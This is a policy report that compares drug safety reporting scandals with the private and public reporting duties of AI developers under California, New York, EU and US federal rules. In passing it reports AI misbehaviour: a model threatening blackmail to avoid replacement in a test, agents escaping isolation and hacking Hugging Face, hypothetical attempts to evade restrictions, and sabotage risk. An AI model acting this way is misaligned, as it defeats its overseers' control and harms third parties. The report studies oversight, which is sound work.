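Merck also had worrying results from two trials of rofecoxib in people with Alzheimer's disease or early memory loss. The researchers Bruce Psaty and Richard Kronmal, who studied documents from lawsuits, reported in 2008 that an internal Merck analysis in April 2001 had found 34 deaths among patients assigned to rofecoxib and 12 among a similar number on placebo. The safety update that Merck sent the FDA that July used a different method, which left out many deaths after patients had stopped treatment and made the difference look much smaller, at 29 deaths to 17. Merck called the criticism misleading and said it had given the agency the data properly.

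The FDA did not have Merck's internal analysis, but it had known about the heart attacks in VIGOR since June 2000. In February 2001 its staff prepared two reports on possible heart problems with Vioxx. According to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*, outside scientists urged the FDA to require another safety trial, but it did not. In September 2001 the agency warned Merck that its promotion of the drug played down the VIGOR results.

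Merck added information about the heart risk to Vioxx's label in April 2002, 22 months after the FDA received the VIGOR results. The FDA did not yet have the power to order label changes, so it had to negotiate the wording with Merck. Sandra Kweder, a senior FDA official, told Congress in 2005 that this power would have been helpful.

Merck withdrew rofecoxib in September 2004, after a trial called APPROVe found that patients who had taken the drug for at least 18 months had more heart attacks and strokes than patients on a placebo. Naproxen could not explain this result, because the comparison group had not been assigned to take it. Merck maintained that it had acted responsibly throughout and had withdrawn the drug voluntarily. In 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the American lawsuits, without admitting fault.

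Nobody knows how many people rofecoxib harmed. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib* applies the 16 extra cases per 1,000 patients in APPROVe to the more than 80 million people who had used the drug, and gets a possible worldwide total of 1.3 million extra heart attacks and strokes. This is probably much too high, because many of those people took the drug for only a short time. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* estimates about 100,000 unnecessary heart attacks in the United States, including about 10,000 deaths. Even if that estimate is several times too high, the 22-month delay mattered, because doctors could have given many of these patients a different painkiller.

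### Rosiglitazone

GSK's diabetes drug rosiglitazone (Avandia) also came onto the market in 1999. Several early trials had found more heart problems in patients taking it than in those on a placebo. According to *Thiazolidinediones*, European regulators asked in 2000 for a long-term study of the risk, which became the RECORD trial.

GSK later pooled 42 of its own trials. It found that myocardial ischaemia, a lack of blood supply to the heart muscle that can cause a heart attack, was about 31% more common in patients taking rosiglitazone. The FDA received this analysis in August 2006 and began its own, but for the next nine months it did not warn the public about GSK's result.

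Steven Nissen, a cardiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, and the statistician Kathy Wolski reached a similar result from outside. They also analysed 42 trials, though not exactly the same ones, and took many of their data from GSK's public register. The lawsuit over the antidepressant paroxetine had helped outsiders get these data, as GSK set up the register around the time of the suit. The first results GSK planned to post there came from 65 trials of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone, according to KFF Health News' *GlaxoSmithKline To Begin Posting Clinical Trial Results Online Today*.

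Nissen and Wolski published their analysis in May 2007. Another team published a meta-analysis of four longer trials later that year.

| Analysis | Patients | Outcome | Relative risk or odds with rosiglitazone (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSK's pooled analysis, sent to the FDA in 2006 | About 14,000 | Myocardial ischaemia | 1.31 (1.01–1.70) |
| Nissen and Wolski, 2007 | 27,847 | Heart attack | 1.43 (1.03–1.98) |
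| Meta-analysis of four trials, 2007 | 14,291 | Heart attack | 1.42 (1.06–1.93) |
| RECORD, final results, 2009 | 4,447 | Heart attack | 1.14 (0.80–1.63) |

Small changes in method could greatly affect Nissen and Wolski's finding because their 42 trials included only 158 heart attacks. When other researchers applied different statistical corrections, which *Thiazolidinediones and Cardiovascular Risk* calls arguably more appropriate, the increase was no longer statistically significant. Also, none of the trials had been designed to measure heart problems.

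The reaction was still swift. In July 2007 the FDA's outside advisers voted 20 to 3 that rosiglitazone increased the risk of myocardial ischaemia, and later that year the drug got a boxed warning about that risk. In 2010 the FDA restricted its use and European regulators took it off the market.

*Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes* reports that RECORD found no overall increase in hospital admissions or deaths from heart disease, with a hazard ratio of 0.99 (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.16). There were too few heart attacks to tell whether the drug affected their risk. An FDA reviewer doubted that GSK had counted all the events correctly, so the agency asked for an independent review of the data. That review, by the Duke Clinical Research Institute, confirmed the original findings, according to *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates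 in Canada*. In 2013 the FDA decided to lift most of its restrictions on the drug.

Rosiglitazone may therefore raise the risk of heart attacks only slightly, or not at all, although the evidence that it increases heart failure is stronger. Nissen and Wolski still did the public a service, because doctors deserved to know about a possible danger that GSK and the FDA were already studying. But a warning can be hard to correct once it is public, as it was here, and rosiglitazone did not return to the European market.

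GSK had broken the law on reporting, whatever the drug's true risk. In July 2012 it pleaded guilty to leaving data on the drug's cardiovascular safety out of its required periodic reports to the FDA, according to the US Department of Justice's *GlaxoSmithKline Pleads Guilty and is Sentenced to Pay One Billion Dollars* (2012). Prosecutors said the omissions occurred between 2001 and 2007 and included data from two studies GSK had started in response to European regulators' concerns about the drug's effects on the heart. The plea was part of a $3 billion settlement that also covered paroxetine and other drugs. GSK's chief executive, Andrew Witty, expressed regret and said the conduct came from "a different era for the company".

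The FDA cannot rely on periodic reports if the company leaves out studies, even ones that later turn out to be reassuring.

### Roche's unassessed reports

In early 2012, MHRA inspectors carried out a routine inspection of the British offices of the Swiss drug company Roche. During the inspection, Roche identified about 80,000 reports that nobody had assessed to decide whether they should go to European regulators. Of these, 15,161 recorded a patient's death, according to the European Medicines Agency (2012). Inspectors also found problems with how Roche had handled about 23,000 suspected reactions from its other reporting systems and about 600 from clinical trials.

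The 80,000 reports came from an American programme run by Genentech, a Roche subsidiary, to help patients with insurance and the cost of their medicines. Its staff and contractors heard about side effects through this work. They also recorded every death, whatever the cause, to know when to stop shipping medicine and claiming from insurers. In 2013 Genentech found about 1.2 million more records that might contain safety information, according to the High Court judgment in *Roche v SOS for Health* (Carr, 2014).

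Roche said its failure to report adverse events was not intentional, Chemistry World reported. Roche later reduced its count to 23,000 unreported events, 13,000 of them fatal, according to PharmaTimes' *Roche Kadcyla OK, drugs cleared as safe after EU probe*. Kent Woods, the head of the MHRA, called the company's actions "unacceptable".

European regulators reviewed the missing data on 19 centrally approved medicines and many others approved by individual countries. According to the European Medicines Agency, they found no important new safety concerns and did not change their advice to patients. Nobody could have known the backlog was harmless without reading it. One likely reason for the finding is that several of the medicines were cancer drugs, and many of the patients probably died of cancer. Doctors may also have reported some of the same cases directly.

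In October 2012 the EMA opened the first investigation under the EU regulation on fines for drug companies. Roche then became less cooperative about how regulators used their inspections. One of its managers told the High Court that companies tend to accept inspectors' findings without argument to stay on good terms, even when the findings don't strictly follow the law. Roche argued that the MHRA should have explained that evidence from a second inspection in 2013 would go into a case that could end in a fine, so that Roche could take legal advice or claim its right to silence.

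Roche also argued that it should not be liable for reports that its contractors had never passed on, according to Arnold & Porter (2014). The court declined to rule on this. The argument would be harder to make under current reporting rules, which cover what contractors know. In December 2015 the Court of Appeal ruled that the second inspection and the sharing of its results were lawful, according to Monckton Chambers' *Medicines Regulator's Inspection of Roche was lawful, says Court of Appeal* (2015).

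The European Commission closed the case in December 2017 without fining Roche. It was satisfied with Roche's improvements, and the company said it accepted all the inspection findings, according to the European Medicines Agency's *European Commission closes infringement procedure against Roche*. The investigation was confidential, so outsiders cannot judge whether the Commission was too lenient.

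### Published and unpublished accounts of the same trials

People remember rofecoxib and paroxetine because they were scandals, so these cases can't show how often published accounts leave out harms. Golder, Loke and colleagues (2016) looked more systematically in *Reporting of Adverse Events in Published and Unpublished Studies*. They searched 15 databases and found 28 studies that compared what published and unpublished sources reported about the harms of medical treatments, mostly drugs. The published sources were generally peer-reviewed journal articles, and the unpublished ones included company trial reports, regulators' files and entries in trial registers.

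The most useful comparisons matched a journal article with an unpublished account of the same trial. A median of 46% of the published versions contained information on adverse events, compared with 95% of the unpublished ones. In the eleven studies that compared the number of events in matched accounts, the published versions omitted between 43% and 100% of the events, with a median of 64%. For serious events, the range was 2% to 100%.

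Golder and colleagues also made 24 comparisons of particular harms, such as suicides or breathing problems. The unpublished account had more cases in 18 and the same number in three. The published account had more in the other three, all from the reanalysis of Study 329. The original paper listed more digestive and nervous-system problems than the reanalysis, probably in part because the later researchers moved some events into other categories.

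These gaps can arise without companies hiding harms, because journals limit the length of articles and researchers may list only the most common side effects. The same researchers can report more when they fill in a register's standard form. In a comparison of 202 trials, *Timing and Completeness of Trial Results Posted at ClinicalTrials.gov* found that 99% of the entries in the American register listed all serious adverse events for each treatment group, compared with 63% of the journal articles.

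The 64% figure compares unpublished reports with journal articles. It does not measure what companies kept from regulators, who often had those reports, and a drug's label may include harms that the articles leave out. But doctors learn about drugs from journals as well as labels, and regulators do not control what journals print.

Conclusions usually stayed the same when unpublished data were added. Golder and colleagues found 20 meta-analyses that estimated a risk with and without unpublished data. Adding the data made the estimate more precise in 15 of them, turned three non-significant increases in risk into significant ones, and did the opposite in one case. The researchers warned against reading much into so few examples and noted that studies finding large gaps may be more likely to be published, which would make the problem look worse than it is.

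### How the gaps came to light

Routine inspection exposed Roche's backlog but not the problems with the other three drugs. Inspectors check whether a company has sent the regulator what it should, so they would not normally notice that a journal article had left out three heart attacks or that a company was promoting a failed trial as a success.

Lawsuits revealed much of what the public knows about paroxetine and rofecoxib, because courts can make companies hand over internal documents. CMAJ reported that Spitzer's office also used the leaked document on paroxetine as evidence. But people usually sue after the harm is done, and a settlement can end a case before all the documents become public. The memo about the missing heart attacks in VIGOR surfaced five years after the paper came out, when rofecoxib was already off the market.

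Some of the information came from insiders. David Graham, a drug safety scientist at the FDA, studied a large health insurer's medical records and found a higher risk of heart attacks at high doses of rofecoxib. In November 2004, he told a Senate committee that his supervisors had pressed him to soften his conclusions. The FDA denied suppressing his work and said he had revised his conclusions voluntarily. GSK employees filed whistleblower lawsuits about the company's marketing, and those lawsuits contributed to the 2012 settlement.

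Outside researchers can work faster than courts, but only if they can get the data. Nissen and Wolski needed GSK's register, and even then they had only summaries of the trials. GSK had each patient's records, with the timing of each event, so it could do a better analysis than its critics. The researchers who reanalysed Study 329 did get patient records, but 14 years after the original paper, and Jureidini said the way GSK provided them made the work much harder than expected.

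Even when a regulator has published its documents, someone has to read them to find where they differ from the public account. In November 2026, the psychiatrist Kevin Kennedy argued in *The FDA considered the key Auvelity trial negative* that the FDA had judged a trial of Auvelity, an antidepressant it has approved, to be negative, although a leading psychiatry journal presented the trial as clearly positive. He says he spent more than 200 hours reading FDA documents, trial documents and legal filings to make the comparison.

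## What AI developers must report privately and publish

Kevin Kennedy could compare two accounts of the Auvelity trial because the FDA had published its account. Anyone who tried to make the same comparison for an AI model in California would have the developer's system card, but not the risk summaries and incident reports that the developer files confidentially with the state.

### What California requires developers to publish

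SB 53 took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the enacted text. The law defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

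A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework that explains how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The framework covers how the developer decides that a model is dangerously capable, what safeguards it then applies, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The law lets the developer decide what these policies are, but the state can seek a fine if the developer does not follow its own framework. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

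The developer must also publish a transparency report on each new model by the time it releases the model. It can include this information in a system card, as most developers already did. Every frontier developer must give its website and a way to contact it, along with the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework.

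A smaller developer could therefore comply without mentioning any dangers. Even a large developer has to discuss only catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model would also have to contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. The risk that a model gives dangerous medical advice to thousands of people, one at a time, would not count. A drug label, by contrast, lists even common and minor side effects.

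Many system cards go well beyond the legal minimum. The Claude 4 card, which Anthropic published before SB 53 became law, described an experiment in which the model was given information that the engineer about to replace it was having an affair. The model indicated that it would blackmail the engineer. But developers choose whether to include such findings.

A developer may redact what it publishes where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the full version for five years. The FDA also withholds trade secrets, but the agency decides what to withhold, whereas an AI developer redacts its own documents.

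SB 53 also has no equivalent of a safety-related label change. A developer must publish a new transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model, but not when it learns something new about an existing one. If a developer discovers six months after release that its model is much better at designing pathogens than the original tests showed, the rules on transparency reports do not require it to correct the card. A separate rule forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. The original card would probably fall under that exception, because the developer believed it when it was written.

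### What California receives in private

The confidential reports go to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which also handles disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. It receives internal-use summaries from large developers and critical safety incident reports from all frontier developers.

A large developer must send Cal OES "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk" from its own use of its models every three months. It can set another reasonable schedule by notifying Cal OES in writing, and it doesn't need Cal OES's approval.

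The law does not specify what the summary should contain. Drug companies must estimate a drug's use and count reactions to it in their periodic safety reports, but an AI developer does not have to state how many copies of a model it ran, what work they did or how often they misbehaved. The law also does not set how often the developer must assess the risk. That depends on the developer's framework.

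A critical safety incident is one of four things:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

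The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must also alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Drug companies also have 15 days to submit an expedited report, but a valid report of a suspected reaction is enough to start their deadline. An AI developer's deadline starts when it discovers a "critical safety incident", and its report must explain why the event qualifies as one. The law otherwise requires the report to include only the date, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use.

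Members of the public can use the same reporting system. Cal OES must review developers' reports, but it can choose whether to review reports from the public.

The incident reports and the internal-use summaries are both exempt from the California Public Records Act because, according to the legislature, disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Within Cal OES, only staff with a specific need to know may see the internal-use summaries. Cal OES and the state attorney general may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. The provision that allows this does not mention internal-use summaries.

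From January 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed. The report will contain only anonymised and aggregated information, and the office must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. It need not cover the internal-use summaries or include the number received. If there are only one or two incidents in a year, the office may find it hard to say much about them without identifying the company.

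SB 53 also protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of any such developer's annual revenue.

### How internal-use reports became confidential

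The July 2025 version of California's *SB 53* would have required a large developer to post on its website "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, on a schedule set out in its safety protocol. The developer could have made redactions but would have had to explain them, according to the Assembly privacy committee's July analysis of the bill.

Amendments in early September removed this requirement. The committee's September analysis of *SB 53* lists the change among several that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The amended bill has developers send a summary of the assessment to Cal OES, a state office, instead of publishing the assessment itself. Cal OES may therefore receive less information than the public would have under the July version, depending on how much developers redacted.

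The same round of changes affected other parts of the reporting system.

| | July 2025 version | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Internal-use assessments | Published, with redactions | Summaries sent confidentially to Cal OES |
| Risk assessments of released models | Results published | Summaries published |
| Reasons for releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk | Published | Not required |
| Unauthorised access to model weights | Always a critical safety incident | Only if it leads to death or injury |
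| Loss of control that damages property | Always a critical safety incident | Only if the damage is catastrophic |
| Recipient of incident reports | Attorney general | Cal OES |

Lawmakers also dropped a plan for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty to $1 million from the $10 million added after the July version. One change made the bill stricter by lowering the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 people killed or seriously injured to more than 50.

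The committee considered the private summaries important because the most serious risks may arise well before release, and transparency reports cover only released models. The same reasons support telling the public something about internal use. A drug's confidential file and its label cover the same product, but an internal-use summary may cover an unreleased model that has no system card.

The amended bill went into print less than a week before the committee's hearing on 11 September. The committee noted that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

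### New York's version

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry*, 2025). She had already agreed with legislators to change it. She thought the original "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). By late March 2026 she had signed a replacement modelled closely on California's law (MLex, *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law*, 2026). The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027.

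The two states require nearly the same contents in the framework and the system card, and they define a critical safety incident in nearly the same way. New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the text Hochul signed, differs mainly in how the state receives and uses the private reports.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Cal OES | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
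| Internal-use summary | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer requests and the office accepts |
| Incident report | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of having enough facts for a reasonable belief |
| Sharing internal-use summaries with other agencies | Not mentioned | Allowed |
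| Annual report | From 2027, on incidents | From 2028, on incidents and anything else the office considers relevant to model safety |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

New York's office can refuse a developer's request to report annually instead of quarterly. California would presumably have to argue that the developer's schedule was not "reasonable". New York also defines more clearly when the incident deadline starts. A developer with good reason to believe an incident has occurred cannot delay its report until it finishes investigating.

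The New York act seems to contain a drafting error. The exemption from the state's freedom of information law covers assessments of internal use "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one", but the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422. The legislature clearly meant to keep the summaries private, since the act also requires the office to collect them confidentially and protect them from unauthorised access. However, someone who wanted to see one might argue in court that the exemption doesn't cover it.

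New York State Senate's *A. 9449*, the matching Assembly bill, lets New York's office write rules to implement the act and consider requiring developers to report or publish more, including information after a critical safety incident. California's law does not give Cal OES a similar power. However, Morrison Foerster notes in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* that New York's act lacks California's whistleblower protections, and that the amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

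Large developers must also register with the New York office, name their main owners, provide three contacts and pay a share of the office's costs. The office is new and small, and made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). In November the attorney general, Letitia James, announced a separate unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

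Since New York can share internal-use summaries, other states may eventually see them. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using a secure platform that financial regulators already have. Illinois has adopted a framework similar to California's, according to the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), so at least one more state would be interested.

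### The EU's Model Report

The European Union asks for a much fuller private document. Its AI Act imposes extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models could cause large-scale harm. The act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A company can show that it meets these duties by signing the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, but the act still applies to it.

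A signatory must send the European AI Office, part of the Commission, a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. The report describes the model and how the company expects people to use it. It explains why the company considers the risks acceptable, how much margin for error remains, and what would change that judgment. It also covers the company's risk assessments, its safeguards, and any reports from independent evaluators. The AI Office receives the report unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions.

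Under the code, the company must also include at least five randomly chosen examples of the testers' inputs and the model's outputs for each relevant test. The AI Office can ask for more. Five examples can show whether a test was a sensible measure of the danger, but they won't reveal a rare behaviour.

The company must update its Model Report if it has reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model and its use have not changed. This makes the Model Report closer to a drug company's periodic safety report than anything in SB 53 is. But the Model Report is due when a model goes on the market, while the American internal-use summaries can also cover models that are never put on the market.

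Signatories publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate large-scale risks. The summary describes the risk assessment results and the safeguards in general terms. Signatories can leave out commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken their safeguards if published.

The code sets different deadlines for different serious incidents. They run from the day the company becomes aware that its model was involved.

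| Serious incident | Deadline for first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The company must report an incident if it suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model was involved, even without proof. This is much closer to the drug rules than California's approach is. Reportable incidents include a single death, or a serious security breach even if nobody is hurt. The company sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

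The legal duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models that were on the market before August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

### The federal framework and voluntary risk reports

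The United States has no federal law like SB 53. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework in which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). But that same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. The government's position resembles the FDA's before it gained the power to order label changes.

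Under the framework, the government examines a model, but it is unclear what written reports developers have to provide. In early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). A month earlier, Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reported that companies were starting to adopt a "self-regulatory safety framework" that President Trump had laid out.

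A federal system could also change what the states receive. California and New York both let a developer meet its incident-reporting duty by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated as at least substantially equivalent. New York would still get a copy of each report, but California might not. Neither state could easily judge whether a federal framework was equivalent if its terms were secret.

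Some developers publish more about internal risk than any law requires. In October 2025, Anthropic released a *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* on whether its models, mainly Claude Opus 4, might undermine the company's own work, for instance by tampering with safety research or planting flaws in code. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required every large developer to publish this kind of assessment.

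A voluntary promise can become binding in California because a large developer must follow its own framework. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, argued that OpenAI might have broken this law. The group told Forlini (2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*) that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including on loss of control, but had not done so for its latest models. The rule gives developers a reason to promise less, since it does not require them to publish assessments they never committed to publishing.

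### The nearest drug counterparts

Most of these documents have a recognisable counterpart in drug safety, although few of the pairs match closely.

| AI document | Nearest drug counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| System card | Label | No regulator controls the text |
| Frontier AI framework | Master file on a company's pharmacovigilance system | The framework is public, while the master file is for regulators |
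| Internal-use summary | Periodic safety report | The summary has no set contents and no pool of case reports behind it |
| Critical safety incident report | Expedited report | It covers far fewer events, and in California the deadline does not start with a mere suspicion |
| Incident report from the public | MedWatch report | The state does not have to review it |
| Annual anonymised incident report | The FDA's public database of adverse events | Readers get totals once a year and cannot search individual cases |
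| EU Model Report | Safety evidence in an application for approval, followed by periodic safety reports | The company can release the model without waiting for approval |
| Published summary of a Model Report | Label | The company decides what to leave out |
| Federal access before release | FDA review before approval | Developers take part voluntarily, at least officially |
| Voluntary risk report | A drug company's own register of trial results | It contains the company's reasoning as well as its results |

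### Case reports and self-assessments

The most serious mismatch is between the internal-use summary and the periodic drug safety report. Both are scheduled, confidential reports in which a company judges its own product, but the drug company is interpreting cases that mostly other people reported.

The 30 reports of liver failure on the arthritis drug came from doctors and patients outside the manufacturer, which did not choose who fell ill or who reported it. If the manufacturer dismisses the signal in its periodic safety report, the regulator can read the 30 cases and disagree.

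Suppose an AI developer uses an unreleased model to write code, and the model carries out 100,000 tasks in three months. Monitoring software flags 200 of them. Staff investigate and decide that in 12 cases the model tried to get around a restriction, for example by using a password nobody had given it. They consider the attempts clumsy and conclude that the risk of catastrophe is low. The developer then sends Cal OES a summary of that conclusion.

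Cal OES does not have the 12 cases or the 188 that staff dismissed. Unless the developer chooses to tell it, the office won't know whether there were 12 attempts or 1,200, or whether the software monitored all the tasks or only a tenth. The developer decided what to monitor, what counted as an attempt, how worrying the attempts were and how much to tell the state. This is the discretion in self-assessments that Gailmard and colleagues warned about. Incident reports would not provide this information either, because a clumsy attempt that hurts nobody is unlikely to show "materially increased catastrophic risk".

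Drug companies can also leave things out, as GSK did with data on rosiglitazone. But the law specified what GSK's periodic reports had to contain, so prosecutors could point to the missing studies, and GSK pleaded guilty to a crime. It would be harder to prove that an AI developer had left something out of a summary with no required contents, because the state would probably have to show that the summary was materially misleading.

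Companies also send regulators annual safety reports on drugs still in trials, which might seem a closer comparison for an unreleased AI model than drugs already on the market. Even for these drugs, the evidence starts with doctors who examine individual patients and must promptly report serious adverse events to the company, whether or not they blame the drug. The doctors are not fully independent, since the company pays for the trial, but they have duties to their patients. When an AI model misbehaves inside its developer, the only evidence may come from the developer's employees and its monitoring software.

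An AI developer can record everything its model does, while a drug company usually learns of a reaction only if somebody suspects the drug and reports it. A good internal assessment could therefore miss much less than spontaneous reporting does. But a state that receives only a summary cannot tell a thorough assessment from a careless one. *Trust but Verify* describes SB 53 as a law under which government trusts companies to manage and disclose their risks but checks their claims, and recommends that California strengthen its ability to evaluate them.

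### What is known about filings so far

Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the public page of California's portal for these reports, explains what developers can submit but does not show how many reports have arrived or who sent them. The first annual report on incidents is not due until 2027.

*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state concluded the best-known AI incident of 2026 fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of a group of AI agents, most of them copies of an unreleased research model, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but according to Narayan, they found a way to communicate, worked together to reach the internet, and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that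 hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI published its own account of the hack. It may also have discussed the incident in an internal-use summary, but the public cannot find out whether it did. The following month, the company asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

In September, California's Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI for more information about its models' security and risks, as Duball reported. On 16 November he sued the company, alleging that it had misled the public about how unsafe its products were and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). No court has ruled on these claims yet. If the case continues, it may make internal documents public, as lawsuits over paroxetine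 and rofecoxib did.

New York will reveal slightly more about who is filing. Large developers must register by 1 January 2027, and the state will publish a list of those that have. The list will not show whether they have submitted their internal-use summaries.

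## Who checks the public document against the private one

Suppose the developer in the last example releases its model with a system card stating that the model "rarely" tries to get around restrictions. Its private records may contain either 12 or 1,200 attempts per 100,000 tasks. On a European drug label, the first rate would count as rare and the second, 1.2%, as common. Regulators have defined those words for drug labels, but nobody has defined them for system cards.

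If a drug label were wrong in this way, the FDA could use the confidential file to find the error, inspect the company's records, order new wording and, if the company refused, stop it from shipping the drug. No single body has all these powers over an AI model.

| | Routinely receives private reports | Can demand more records | Can change the public text | Can stop sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA (drugs) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
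| Cal OES | Yes, mostly summaries | No express power | No | No |
| New York's AI office | Yes, mostly summaries | Perhaps, by making rules | Perhaps, by making rules | No |
| State attorneys general | No | Yes, by subpoena | Only through a court | Only through a court |
| European AI Office | Yes, in detail | Yes | No direct power | Yes, in the EU |
| US Commerce Department | Not under any published rule | Unclear | No | In effect, through export controls |

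### State offices and attorneys general

Cal OES might receive a summary that mentions the 1,200 attempts, but SB 53 does not require it to compare the summary with the system card or empower it to correct the card. California's attorney general can sue over a misleading card but does not routinely receive the summaries, so he would usually need some other reason for suspicion, such as a tip from an employee. In OpenAI's case, he sent his subpoena after the attack on Hugging Face became public. New York's office may share the summaries with other agencies, so the attorney general's new unit there could in principle read both documents.

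SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements also covers statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. But the law makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

The word "rarely" would probably pass this test because it is vague, it describes clumsy attempts that hurt nobody, and the staff who wrote it may have believed it. An internal message showing that they chose the word to hide 1,200 attempts would defeat the good-faith defence, but the attorney general would first have to obtain the message.

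The exception makes sense because, without it, the state could fine a developer for an honest forecast that turned out wrong, and the developer's lawyers would advise it to publish as little as possible.

The fines are small, at most $1 million for a first violation in either state. SB 53 also does not expressly authorize courts to order a developer to correct a card, although California's general law on unfair business practices allows injunctions.

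The First Amendment might prevent a state from controlling the wording of system cards the way the FDA controls the wording of drug labels. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that parts of a California law requiring social media companies to report on their content moderation probably violated the companies' freedom of speech. AI developers could make a similar argument against an official who tried to dictate a system card's wording.

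### The European AI Office

The European AI Office comes closest to a drug regulator. It receives the full Model Report, can demand further documents and can test the model. Under the AI Act, the Commission can also ask a company to reduce a risk, restrict access to a model or withdraw it from the EU market. It can fine a company that refuses or that supplies misleading information. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be 3% of that revenue, or $600 million. California's maximum is $1 million for a single violation.

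The office has much less control over what the public reads. Companies that sign the EU's code publish a summary of the Model Report only where necessary, and they write it themselves. The office could tell a company that publication was necessary or that a summary was inadequate, but it has no procedure like the FDA's for settling the wording. Its enforcement powers took effect only in August 2026, so it is too early to know how strictly it will use them.

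### The export-control order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls that kept Anthropic's two most advanced models off the market for 19 days. According to Lawfare, OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. So the US government can take a model off the market regardless of the executive order's language on licensing.

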